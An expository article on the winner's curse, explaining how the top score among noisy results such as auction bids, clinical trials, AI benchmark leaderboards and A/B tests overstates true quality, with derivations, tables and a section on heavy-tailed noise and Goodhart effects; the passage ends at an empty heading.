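# The winner's curse in research: how far the best of many noisy results overstates real progress

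## Why the best-looking result tends to disappoint

The winner's curse is a statistical bias that appears when someone measures several things imperfectly and keeps the one with the highest measurement. On average, that measurement is higher than the real value, even if each individual measurement is unbiased. Three petroleum engineers described the effect in 1971, after studying what oil companies had paid for drilling rights. Researchers have since found it in clinical trials, genetic studies and rankings of AI models. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse.

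Many research results are winners in this sense, because people mostly hear about a new method when it has scored well. Part of a good score is usually luck, which a second measurement would not repeat.

### How unbiased measurements give a biased winner

Call each competing result, method, model or treatment a candidate. For every candidate,

measured effect = true effect + noise.

The true effect is the improvement the candidate would show in an error-free measurement of the whole population of interest, such as all patients with a disease or all programming tasks of some kind. The measured effect is the improvement it shows in a finite evaluation. Noise is the difference between them, the part that would change if the evaluators started again with new test items, new subjects or new random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements in training or running a model). Suppose a model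 would solve 70% of all tasks of a certain kind. Its score on a test of 500 such tasks drawn at random has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so a result of 68% or 72% would be ordinary. The test is unbiased if the noise averages to zero over many repetitions.

The standard example comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). An analyst compares three options that are all truly worth zero and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. All three estimates fall below zero only one time in eight, so the highest is above zero seven times in eight, and it averages 0.85.

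That number takes a few steps to derive. The gap between any two of the estimates averages 2/√π, or about 1.13. For any three numbers, the three pairwise gaps add up to twice the distance from the highest to the lowest, so this distance averages 3 × 1.13 / 2, or about 1.69. By symmetry, the highest estimate is on average half that distance above zero, or about 0.85.

Unbiased estimates can still produce this overstatement because the analyst quotes an option's estimate only when it wins. Over many repetitions, each of the three options wins a third of the time. Its estimate averages +0.85 when it wins and about −0.42 when it loses, so the errors cancel over all the repetitions and the estimate is unbiased. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about public rankings of language models in *SOTA or Luck?*. Each model's score is an unbiased average over the test's tasks, but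 sorting the scores adds an error that "no single-model standard error can capture".

For a given amount of noise, the best-looking of three results overstates its true value most, on average, when the three options are equally good. The winner's noise cannot exceed the largest noise among the candidates, and it always equals the largest when the true values are tied. When the options differ, the best one sometimes wins without much luck. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) shows how fast this bias falls as three evenly spaced options move apart. The distances and the bias below are in standard deviations of the noise.

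| Distance between neighbouring options | Winner's estimate minus its own true value, on average | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The decline is slow at first. When the distance is one standard deviation, the analyst picks the right option almost three times in four but still overestimates it by more than half a standard deviation.

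### Three quantities that share a name

Writers on the subject do not all subtract the same thing from the winner's score. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of how companies should read experiments that compare several treatments, separate three quantities:

- The selective winner's curse is the winner's measured value minus the winner's own true value.
- The global winner's curse is the winner's measured value minus the true value of whichever candidate is really best.
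- Regret is the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the one picked. It is what the chooser loses by choosing wrongly.

A reader's comment under lukeprog's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates all three with an example. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each lid shows an estimate of how many are inside. The first lid reads 50 and is exact. The other nine boxes each hold 45 coins, but their estimates are very noisy, and the highest reads 60. Someone who takes the box marked 60 has overestimated it by 15 coins (the selective curse). The label is 10 coins above the contents of the best box (the global curse), and the chosen box holds 5 fewer coins than the best one (the regret). Berman and colleagues show that the selective curse minus the global curse always equals the regret.

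The quantities are easy to mix up. Smith and Winkler originally printed 0.22 where the corrected table has 0.54, and they attributed the mistake to an error in their simulation. The 0.22 matches the global curse for that case. The difference of 0.32 is the regret from the times when the analyst picks the second or third best option.

"Winner's curse" below always means the first quantity, averaged over repetitions. It measures what a reader of research usually wants to know, which is how much worse the winning method will do than its reported score. It is little help in judging whether choosing that method was a mistake. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the decision may well be the best one available and that the error is in the forecast. If the measurements are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the candidates, the top scorer is still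 the best choice. The coin boxes are different because one label was far more trustworthy than the rest.

Researchers can't observe a true effect directly, so they estimate the curse with a second measurement. The selection set is the data they use to compare candidates and choose the winner. A held-out set is data that played no part in producing or choosing the winner. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) defines two measures from this pair. Inflation is a system's score on the selection set minus its score on held-out data. Overstatement is the reported gain over a starting point minus the gain on held-out data. Suppose a system starts at 60 points on the selection set and 61 on held-out data, and its best revision scores 75 on the selection set and 68 on held-out data. The revision's inflation is 7 points. The reported gain is 15 points and the held-out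 gain is 7, so the overstatement is 8. It is one point more than the inflation because the starting system scored one point lower on the selection set than on held-out data. A held-out score is also noisy, but because it had no influence on the choice, the noise is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

### From oil leases to research

Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell worked for the oil company Atlantic Richfield. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the company had won everything it bid on at one sale, then had budget trouble for a couple of years, and wanted them to prevent a repeat. Their 1971 paper observed that drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had earned a lower return since 1950 than a local credit union paid.

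*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) sets out the explanation given by Capen and his co-authors. The oil in a tract of seabed is worth the same to every company, but each company's experts have to estimate how much there is. Their estimates are right on average but vary a great deal. The companies with the highest estimates bid the most, so the winner is likely to be one whose experts guessed far too high. Bids varied enormously at a 1969 sale in Alaska, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Capen and his co-authors wrote that a company should feel "ill" after winning a tract against 50 rivals. A few years later, *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) presented a formal model that supported their hypothesis and extended it well beyond oil.

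*Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel, 2003) recounts that many economists were sceptical. The story required experienced companies to keep making the same expensive mistake, and the companies had a motive to tell it, since rivals who believed it would bid less. Laboratory auctions gave cleaner evidence. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 auctions in which business students bid on jars of coins and paper clips, each jar worth $8. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01.

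A second line of work concerned decisions with no rival bidders. In 1974 K. C. Brown noted that the investment projects a company adopts will tend to fall short of their revenue forecasts, because the company turns down projects with low forecasts. Ten years later J. Richard Harrison and James March wrote about "postdecision surprise", the difference between what a decision delivers and what the decision-maker expected. Smith and Winkler, who cite all of this work, gave the effect its name in decision analysis. Their central claim was that selection itself causes the disappointment, so having more honest analysts would not remove it. They also suspected that this disappointment helps explain why executives distrust analyses that look sound.

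The same arithmetic applies to auctions and research contests, but Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, describes a difference between them. In an oil auction, many judges assess one object. If they share the same biases, their estimates differ only by noise, so the highest estimate is the one with the largest upward error. In research, the candidates are different objects, and some really are better. A high score is therefore evidence of both quality and luck, and the winner is usually better than the average candidate, though by less than it appears.

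The other difference is that the winner of an auction pays. Thaler distinguishes a strong version of the curse, in which the winning bidder loses money, from a mild one, in which the prize is merely worth less than the bidder estimated. Only the mild version carries over to research. Bidders can also protect themselves by bidding less than their own estimate, whereas researchers report benchmark scores without any such reduction. An exaggerated result then mostly harms the people who rely on it. *Why Current Publication Practices May Distort Science* (Young, Ioannidis and Al-Ubaydli, 2008) applies the auction idea to biomedical journals and lists physicians, patients, funding agencies and trainees choosing a field among those who are "cursed". It leaves open whether experienced scientists already discount spectacular papers as experienced traders discount prices.

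A research field is like many teams drawing ideas from a common pool. The ideas vary in quality, and many may do nothing or even some harm. Each team tests its idea on limited data, and the best score gets the most attention. How far that score misleads depends on its reliability, the share of the variance in measured effects that comes from true differences between candidates. The lower the reliability, the more of the winner's lead comes from noise. When reliability is low, adding competitors also makes the bias larger. A reader who knows the reliability can correct for this by shrinkage, pulling the measured effect towards a typical value.

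The bias can arise even when there is only one candidate. Hu and Tang consider a single proposed change that makes a system worse by exactly one standard deviation of the noise. The measurement is unbiased, but the developer adopts the change only if the measured gain is positive. That happens about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. The developer therefore records a harmful change as an improvement of about half a standard deviation on average. The same bias arises when a rule keeps whatever beats the current version or a journal favors positive findings.

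### Other reasons why a result comes out too high

A score can also be too high for reasons other than selection on noise. One common cause in AI is leakage, also called contamination, in which test questions or their answers get into a model's training data and the model does better on those questions than on similar new ones. Using questions the model cannot have seen, such as those in a private test, prevents leakage. But Xu and colleagues point out that the winner's curse persists on private tests because it comes from sampling noise.

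Gaming is a different problem, in which a developer raises the score without raising the ability it is supposed to measure, for instance by making answers longer because the graders prefer long answers. A held-out set of new questions with the same graders would show no inflation, because the high score would recur. Detecting the inflation requires changing the metric or checking the system in actual use.

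Selective publication is the problem most closely related to the winner's curse. Young and colleagues describe the antidepressant trials that companies submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. Almost all the trials with positive results appeared in journals, while those with negative results, with few exceptions, either stayed unpublished or appeared in a form that made them look positive. Young and colleagues regard the winner's curse as a more general statement of publication bias, and selection causes the overstatement in both. A complete leaderboard shows the losers along with the winner, so a statistician can estimate how much of the top score is due to luck. But when failures go unpublished, outsiders don't know how many candidates there were, so the first remedy is to get the failures registered and published.

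The size of the test helps to tell these causes apart. Xu and colleagues calculate that, among closely matched models, using four times as many tasks halves the winner's expected inflation. But adding questions that have also leaked, or that reward the same trick, does not reduce the other two errors. A re-test on new questions is harder to interpret because it removes the effects of both leakage and lucky selection. If a model's score drops by five points on the re-test, we cannot tell from the drop alone how many of those points were due to luck.

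## How the bias grows with the number of competitors

The size of the winner's curse depends on the number of candidates (K), how much their true effects vary (standard deviation s) and how noisy the measurements are (standard deviation e). If the true effects and the noise are both normally distributed, a short formula gives the bias from K, s and e. The next section covers other distributions, which can change the bias a good deal.

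### The normal case, step by step

Suppose first that all the candidates are equally good, so that s = 0. Their measured effects then differ only by noise, and the winner's curse is the average of the largest of K noise values. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, call this average κ(K). *Distribution of the maximum of random variables* (Grossmann, 2022) shows how to compute it. The largest of K independent values is below a given level only if all K values are, so the probability that the maximum is below that level is the probability for a single value raised to the power K. This gives the distribution of the maximum, and a computer can find its mean numerically. For 1,000 values the mean is 3.24, and the maximum falls between 2.68 and 4.05 in 95% of cases. If the noise has a standard deviation of e, all these numbers are e times as large.

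Now let the candidates differ. The variances of independent quantities add up, so measured effects have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is therefore, on average,

measured lead = κ(K) × √(s² + e²).

Only part of this lead is real. That part equals the reliability, which in this notation is s² / (s² + e²). To see why, split each candidate's true lead into two pieces: the reliability times its measured lead, and a remainder. The reliability is the slope of the line that best predicts true leads from measured ones, so the remainder has no correlation with the measured lead. For normal distributions, no correlation means independence. Picking the candidate with the highest measured lead therefore pushes its remainder neither up nor down, and the remainder averages zero. It follows that

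true lead = κ(K) × s² / √(s² + e²)

winner's curse = κ(K) × e² / √(s² + e²).

Hu and Tang derive this result for AI systems that revise themselves and point out that it is the breeder's equation. Animal breeders use this equation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will reappear in the offspring.

With 100 candidates, and a standard deviation of 1 for both true quality (s) and measurement noise (e), the winner's measured lead over the average candidate averages 2.51 × √2, or 3.55. The reliability is one half, so 1.77 of that lead is real and the rest is luck. If the candidates are all equally good and the noise is the same, the winner's measured lead still averages 2.51, but none of it is real.

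A test's reliability depends on the set of candidates as well as on the test. The test of 500 tasks in the previous section had noise of about two percentage points. Among 100 models whose true scores have a standard deviation of five points, its reliability is 86%. The top model leads the average by 13.5 points, of which 1.9 are luck. If the standard deviation of the true scores is one point instead, the reliability drops to 20%, and the top model leads by 5.6 points, of which 4.5 are luck. An unchanged benchmark can thus become a poor guide to which model is best because the models have become more alike.

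The formula measures leads over the average candidate, whereas papers usually report gains over an existing method. The difference matters when most new ideas are worse than what they would replace. Suppose the average candidate in the first example is 2 below the existing method. The winner then appears to beat that method by 1.55, but only half of its lead over the average candidate is real, so it is actually 0.23 worse than the existing method.

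### Why the square-root rule overshoots

Statisticians often approximate κ(K) by √(2 ln K), where ln is the natural logarithm. The table compares this approximation with the exact values. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online guide to calculation methods, gives the exact values for up to 200 candidates.

| Candidates K | κ(K) | √(2 ln K) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 109% |
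| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 8% |

The square root is an upper limit on the expected maximum. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a short proof. For any positive number δ, e^(δ × largest value) cannot exceed the sum of e^(δ × value) over all K values. Taking averages and then logarithms shows that the expected maximum is at most (ln K)/δ + δ/2 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. This limit is lowest when δ = √(2 ln K), where it also equals √(2 ln K). Because the proof replaces a maximum with a sum, the limit can lie well above the true value.

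The gap closes very slowly. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper about random walks on networks, gives the next term in the approximation, which lowers the estimate by 0.48 for 100 candidates and by 0.34 for a billion. In *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) urge people to drop the square-root formula unless the number of draws is "fantastically large". They recommend instead using the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 0.56/K. For 50 candidates this gives 2.28, compared with an exact value of 2.25 and 2.80 from the square-root formula.

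The choice between the exact value and the square-root approximation matters most when there are few candidates. With four candidates, the exact value is 1.03 and the approximation gives 1.67, so an analyst who used the approximation to correct a winner's score would subtract about 60% too much.

### More competitors and better measurements

The next table applies the formula to several cases, all with s = 1.

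| Candidates K | Noise e | Reliability | Measured lead | True lead | Winner's curse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1 | 50% | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50% | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 80% | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 2 | 20% | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

Adding competitors raises both the winner's true quality and the bias in its score, but in each of the first three rows, half of the winner's lead is real. A larger field is therefore no reason to discount a larger fraction of the winner's lead, provided that the newcomers are as good on average as the earlier candidates and the evaluators measure them just as well.

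Better measurement lowers the bias and improves the choice. When the noise falls from 1 to 0.5, the winner's measured lead shrinks from 3.55 to 2.80, but its true lead grows from 1.77 to 2.24. Halving the noise takes about four times as many test items. In this example, it cuts the bias to a third of its original size, compared with half for closely matched candidates and almost a quarter when the noise is already small compared with the real differences.

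These two effects work against each other when the budget is fixed. Suppose a laboratory has enough test runs to evaluate 10 candidates with s = e = 1. If it spreads the same runs over 100 candidates, the noise variance becomes ten times as large. The winner's measured lead nearly quadruples, from 2.18 to 8.32, but the laboratory has picked a worse method, because the winner's true lead falls from 1.09 to 0.76.

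Even a good winner is often not the best candidate. With s = e = 1 and 100 candidates, the truly best one leads the average by 2.51, and the winner falls short of it by about 0.7, a gap that Berman and colleagues call regret. The simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* imply that for the top scorer to have an even chance of being the best, reliability must be about 61% with 10 candidates and about 83% with 100. At any reliability below 100%, the chance of picking the best keeps falling as candidates are added, although the average quality of the pick keeps rising.

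### Gaps between the true values

The formula treats true effects as random draws from a normal distribution. In any particular contest they are fixed, and the gaps near the top matter more than the overall spread. The corrected figures that Smith and Winkler published for three evenly spaced options show this. When neighbouring options are 0.2 noise standard deviations apart, the formula, with s equal to that spacing, gives a bias of 0.83, and the corrected figure is 0.84. At a spacing of 2, the formula gives 0.38, but the corrected figure is 0.21. At a spacing of 3, the formula gives 0.27 and the corrected figure is 0.07.

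The formula is too high in the last two cases because it averages over many possible sets of candidates, including some in which two strong candidates are nearly tied and luck decides between them. Widely and evenly spaced candidates are never that close. The formula can also be too low when a few leaders are nearly identical and the many others are much weaker. The overall spread is then large, but much of the winner's margin over the runner-up can come from noise.

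*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) gives a more general limit for several models scored on the same test items, without assuming normal noise. Differences in true quality can only reduce the expected surplus of the winner's score over the best model's true value. When the models are equally good and the test is long, the first quarter of the items produces half of the winner's final surplus in total points. The surplus per item shrinks as the test goes on.

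### Errors that candidates share

Candidates in the same contest often share part of their error. If a set of test questions happens to be easy, every model scores too high on it, and if the existing method had an unlucky run, every challenger's margin over it is too large. An error that is the same for all candidates cannot change which one wins. *The graph alignment problem* (2024), a work on matching networks, separates this shared error out by writing equally correlated normal errors as one shared term plus an independent term for each candidate. The maximum is the shared term plus the largest independent term. Since the shared term averages zero, only the independent part contributes to the expected bias.

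The e in the formula should therefore include only the noise specific to each candidate. If three quarters of the noise variance is common to all candidates, e is half as large, and the winner among 100 equally good candidates is overstated by 1.25 standard deviations of the total noise, instead of the 2.51 obtained by treating all the noise as independent. The shared noise still makes the winner's score uncertain. A lucky draw of easy questions, for example, inflates every candidate's score, and only a new set of questions would reveal it.

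Adding judges reduces the bias less when the judges share errors. Some leaderboards use a panel of language models to grade answers, and the graders may all favor the style of one competitor. Arbuzov calculates the effect for 20 equally good models in log-odds, a scale on which an increase of one unit turns a 50% chance of success into 73%. With a single judge, the winner is overstated by 2.09. Ten judges with unrelated tastes reduce this to 0.66, but ten judges whose tastes correlate at 0.9 reduce it only to 1.07, and no number of such judges can bring it below 0.89, because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share. This remaining error is not strictly noise, because the same panel would repeat it on new questions.

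### Candidates measured with unequal precision

So far every candidate has had the same amount of noise, but in practice one team may test its method on thousands of cases and another on fifty. Poorly measured candidates turn up too often at both the top and the bottom of the ranking, a pattern that Arbuzov lists among those his model explains. His most extreme example is an auction with ten bidders, one of whom knows the exact value of the item. That bidder wins only if all nine others guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. A perfectly measured method has the same chance of ranking first among ten equally good methods.

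A fixed cutoff above the average also favors noisy candidates. Suppose two groups have the same true spread, s = 1, but the noise is 0.5 in the first and 2 in the second. If candidates must measure at least 2 above average to pass, about 4% of the first group pass and 19% of the second. Among candidates that measure exactly 2 above average, the true value averages 1.6 above average in the first group and 0.4 in the second. Ranking by raw scores is therefore a mistake when precision differs, as it was with the coin boxes in the previous section.

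### Accepting only apparent improvements

A filter that accepts only apparent improvements creates a bias even for a lone candidate, as the harmful change in the previous section showed. The bias is the average of all noise values above the cut-off. For normally distributed noise, this equals the height of the bell curve at the cut-off divided by the probability of exceeding it. The harmful change was one noise standard deviation below zero, so its cut-off is 1. The height there is 0.242 and the probability is 0.159, which gives the overstatement of 1.53. A candidate with no effect passes half the time and is overstated by 0.80. One that is truly better by one standard deviation passes 84% of the time and is overstated by 0.29, and at two standard deviations the bias is only 0.06. Nearly all of the distortion therefore falls on small, useless and harmful changes.

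False acceptances become more common as more changes compete. If ten changes are all harmful by one standard deviation of the noise, and the noise is independent, at least one of them looks like an improvement 82% of the time. Hu and Tang show that zero is the right threshold for adopting a change only when the average proposal has no effect. If proposals lower performance by one point on average, and their true effects vary as much as the noise does, a change is worth adopting only when its measured gain exceeds one point. If all proposals are equally harmful, no measured gain justifies adopting one. In that case, a system that tests each round on fresh data and keeps whatever scores above zero will get steadily worse while recording a gain with every change it adopts.

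Requiring statistical significance raises the bar a result must clear, so the weak effects that pass are more exaggerated. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that significant estimates are biased away from zero, especially when the true effect is small compared with the noise. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites Andrew Gelman and John Carlin's example of a study with only a 6% chance of reaching significance. When such a study does reach significance, it exaggerates the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and has a 24% chance of pointing in the wrong direction. The guide also describes how an exaggerated result can lead to a second trial that is too small. An early trial suggests that a drug cuts the rate of a bad outcome by 35%, so the researchers plan a second trial with 500 patients. The true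 reduction is 8%, which 500 patients are far too few to detect, and the second trial finds nothing.

The bar can also be the current record. Records rise even when nothing improves. With equally good candidates, the best score averages 1.54 noise standard deviations above the true value after 10 attempts, 2.51 after 100 and 3.24 after 1,000. A plot of these records would look like steady progress with diminishing returns. If true quality varies as much as the noise (s = e = 1), the record rises by 2.41 between the 10th and the 1,000th attempt, and half of that is real. Because a challenger must beat the old record's inflated score, a better method can fail to set a record unless the evaluators measure the old winner again.

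### What the formula cannot supply

The formula gives the bias from s, e and K, but we rarely know all three for a research field. A list of scores shows only their total spread, which combines s and e. Suppose 100 methods have measured effects with a standard deviation of two points, and the best is about five points above the average. That lead could be all noise or all true quality, and the scores would look the same either way.

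More detailed data can separate the two. Repeated runs, or results on individual test items, give an estimate of the noise variance, and subtracting it from the variance of the scores gives an estimate of s². Hu and Tang do this from the logs of their systems. The method requires the losers' results as well as the winner's, and the losers' results are often missing. With few candidates or few test items, the estimate is noisy.

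K is hard to count because teams try many variants and publish few, and near-copies of one method are not separate draws. But K affects the bias less than the noise does. Raising K from 100 to 1,000 increases the bias by only 29% if everything else stays the same, while raising the noise from 0.5 to 2 in the table above increases it eightfold. For an outsider judging how far to trust a winning result, a good estimate of the noise relative to the true differences is therefore more useful than an exact count of the competitors.

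## How heavy tails change the bias

A normally distributed quantity lands more than five standard deviations above its average only about once in 3.5 million draws. In distributions with heavier tails, the chance of exceeding a high threshold falls more slowly as the threshold rises. Under a power law with exponent 2, for instance, doubling the threshold divides that chance by only four.

The formula in the previous section assumes that true quality and noise are both normally distributed. Heavier tails change the bias most for the very highest scores, which are the ones that attract attention. A huge measured lead is almost entirely real if true quality has the heavier tail, and almost entirely luck if the noise does.

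### Tweedie's formula

When the noise is normal with standard deviation e, a short formula gives the expected true effect of a candidate whose measured effect is x, whatever the distribution of true quality:

expected true effect = x + e² × (slope of the log density of measured effects at x).

The density describes how common measured effects near x are. In the upper tail it falls as x rises, so its slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, call it Tweedie's formula and trace it to a 1956 paper by Herbert Robbins.

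Candidates with the same score x can have different true effects. As x rises, the height of the bell curve around a true effect θ changes at a relative rate of (θ − x)/e². Averaging this rate over the candidates that score x gives the relative rate for the density of all scores, (average θ − x)/e², which is also the slope of the log density. Solving for the average θ gives the formula. It needs no extra correction for selecting the winner, because once we know a candidate's score, the lower scores of independent rivals add no information about its true effect.

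The table applies the formula with e = 1 to three kinds of true quality.

| Upper tail of true quality | Slope at x = 6 | Expected true effect at x = 6 | Expected true effect at x = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | −3 | 3 | 6 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | about −1 | about 5 | about 11 |
| Power law, exponent 2 | about −0.5 | about 5.5 | about 11.75 |

In the normal case the measured effects have a variance of 2, so the slope at x is −x/2 and half of any score is luck. An exponential tail falls by the same factor with each unit of x, so its slope is constant and the formula subtracts 1 from every high score. For a power law with exponent 2, the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x² and the density to 1/x³. The slope is then −3/x, so the correction shrinks as the score grows.

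As more candidates compete, the winner's curse keeps growing if quality is normally distributed, but levels off at about 1 if quality has an exponential tail. With a power-law tail it eventually falls, because the winner of a very large field is usually a real outlier whose result noise hardly changes.

### Search-engine experiments with a few large gains

Microsoft's search engine Bing provides some of the best data on the tails of true quality. Its engineers run A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed 1,466 of these tests, averaging about 19 million users each. The main metric was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. The measured changes averaged 0.001%, and the middle half spanned only 0.036 percentage points, but the largest gain was 1.5%. Practitioners said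 a 1% gain was worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

They then fitted a model with normal noise and a Student's t distribution of true effects, whose tail follows a power law. The estimated exponent for the main metric was 1.15. Any exponent below 2 implies infinite variance, so this is an extremely heavy tail. The estimates for three other short-term metrics were between 0.8 and 1.3, and those for two measures of long-term engagement were about 4.

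Some good results are untrustworthy even when the tails are heavy. The 2019 paper uses an exponent of 1.31 and a noise level of 0.0224%, which is typical of a Bing test with 20 million users. The next table compares the resulting estimates with those from a normal distribution that Azevedo and co-authors chose to roughly match the mean and variance in the Bing data. The heavy-tailed values in the first two rows follow from the paper's thresholds for adopting ideas that are costly to implement, and the other values follow from its fitted distributions.

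| Measured gain | Measured gain in noise standard deviations | Expected true gain, heavy-tailed quality | Expected true gain, normal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.054% | 2.4 | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 3.6 | 0.050% | 0.031% |
| 0.150% | 6.7 | 0.14% | 0.059% |

Most ideas at Bing do almost nothing, so a gain of 2.4 standard deviations usually comes from a typical idea that got lucky in its test. Such a gain would pass the usual significance test, but on average more than four fifths of it is luck. Luck almost never produces a gain of 6.7 standard deviations, so one that large almost certainly comes from a rare large improvement. An analyst who wrongly assumed that idea quality was normally distributed would treat twice as much of the small gain as real as they should, and would discard more than half of the large one.

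Whether a result counts as large depends on the noise in the test. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, examined a claim that rounding the corners of web buttons raised clicks by 55%. The original test covered 919 visits, which gives the estimate a standard error of about 26 percentage points, so the gain was only about two standard errors from zero. The largest companies seldom see real gains of more than 2% or 3%. Three new tests with roughly two to three million users each found gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant.

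### Many small tests or a few large ones

The tail of true quality also affects how a laboratory should divide its testing budget. In the normal example of the previous section, spreading a fixed budget over 100 candidates instead of 10 led to a worse choice, because the noise in each test became √10, or about 3.2, times as large while the best true effect grew much less. If quality follows a power law with exponent 2, the best true effect also becomes about 3.2 times as large, so the best candidate is worth more and still stands out from the noise about as clearly as before.

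Azevedo and co-authors find that, when tests are small, a company should test a few ideas with many users each if the tail exponent α is above 3, and many ideas with fewer users each if it is below 3. In their heuristic argument, a company adopts only ideas that measure at least five standard errors above the average, so it catches nearly every idea whose true effect exceeds seven standard errors. With n users per test, the standard error is proportional to 1/√n, and the total gain from ideas above that level is proportional to n^((α−1)/2). If α is 5, doubling the size of a small test quadruples its value, so the company should concentrate its users on a few ideas. If α is 1.15, doubling the size adds only about 5%, so it should test twice as many ideas instead.

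Azevedo and colleagues (2018) estimated that Bing would raise its expected gains by about 18% if it tested 20% more ideas with correspondingly smaller samples. They warn against applying the Bing estimates to newer products or other fields. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020), the published version of this work, also recommends trying more ideas when their quality has a very heavy tail.

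This advice also requires light-tailed noise. The sampling error in an average over millions of users is close to normal, but errors caused by faults in the experiment are not. For example, if the way a test redirects users makes one version of a page load more slowly, the test measures the combined effect of the delay and the new design. Azevedo and colleagues point out that a few such errors could make normal true effects look heavy-tailed, so they dropped every experiment that showed signs of trouble. Kohavi and co-authors describe a test at the Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, where rounded corners on a donation box showed a 15% loss. The staff found this implausible, and an outside statistician traced it to a bug in how the software assigned users or recorded the data.

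### When the noise has the heavier tail

Suppose now that true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and that the noise follows a power law with exponent 2. The scores have the same distribution as when quality followed the power law and the noise was normal, because each score is the sum of the two. But Tweedie's formula now gives the expected noise instead of the expected quality. A score of 6 is on average about 5.5 noise and 0.5 quality, and a score of 12 contains only about 0.25 of quality. Two research fields could therefore publish identical lists of scores even if the top result is almost entirely real in one field and almost entirely noise in the other.

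With heavy-tailed noise, the largest error also grows much faster with the number of candidates, K. If the chance that the noise exceeds t is 1/t^α, then about one of the K candidates will have noise above K^(1/α). When α is 2, this level rises from 10 to 100 as K grows from 100 to 10,000. With normal noise, the expected maximum grows roughly as √(ln K), and the same increase in K raises it only from 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations.

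Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens at the extreme. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their subject is the training of language models against a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges, but one of their theorems applies to any selection by score. Let V be a candidate's true effect and X its noise, with V and X independent. The theorem, number 5 in the paper, requires that:

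- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential. This means that for two independent draws of the noise, P(X₁ + X₂ > t) / P(X > t) approaches 2 as t grows.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches 0 for some p greater than 1.

As t grows, the average of V among candidates with V + X ≥ t then approaches the average of V among all candidates, so the candidates with the very highest scores are, on average, about as good as candidates picked at random.

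The second condition means that when the sum of two noise draws is large, one huge draw nearly always accounts for it. The limit is 2 because either draw can be the huge one. Power laws satisfy this condition, but normal distributions do not. The third condition holds whenever quality is normally distributed and the noise follows a power law. If both follow power laws, it holds only if the exponent for quality exceeds the exponent for noise by more than 1.

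The proof depends on how a candidate can reach a very high threshold t. Its quality alone could be close to t, but noise of that size is far more common. Quality and noise could both be fairly large, but that takes two unlikely events together. A very bad candidate would need even more noise than t. The candidates that reach t are therefore mostly of ordinary quality with one enormous error, and among these, better quality gives almost no advantage. A candidate of quality 3 needs noise above 97 to reach 100, and under a power law with exponent 2, that is only 6% more likely than the noise above 100 that a candidate of quality 0 needs. With normal noise, by contrast, a candidate of quality 3 is about 170 billion times as likely as one of quality 0 to reach even a threshold of 10.

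A companion theorem shows that if the noise has a light enough tail, as normal noise does, and quality has no upper limit, the winner's expected quality rises without limit as the threshold rises. Exponential noise is a borderline case. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when true quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and the noise is exponential, expected quality rises with the score up to a certain point, then stays constant.

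They also study the correlation between score and quality among the top candidates. When both quality and noise are normal, this correlation falls to zero extremely slowly. When the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality, the correlation can become negative, so that among the top candidates, higher scorers tend to be worse. This agrees with Theorem 5, in which expected quality first rises with the score and then falls back towards the average. If score and quality have a correlation of 0.99 over all candidates, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive by their rough rule for power-law noise. By a similar rule for normal noise, selection can go down to about one candidate in 50 billion.

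### Errors that depend on quality

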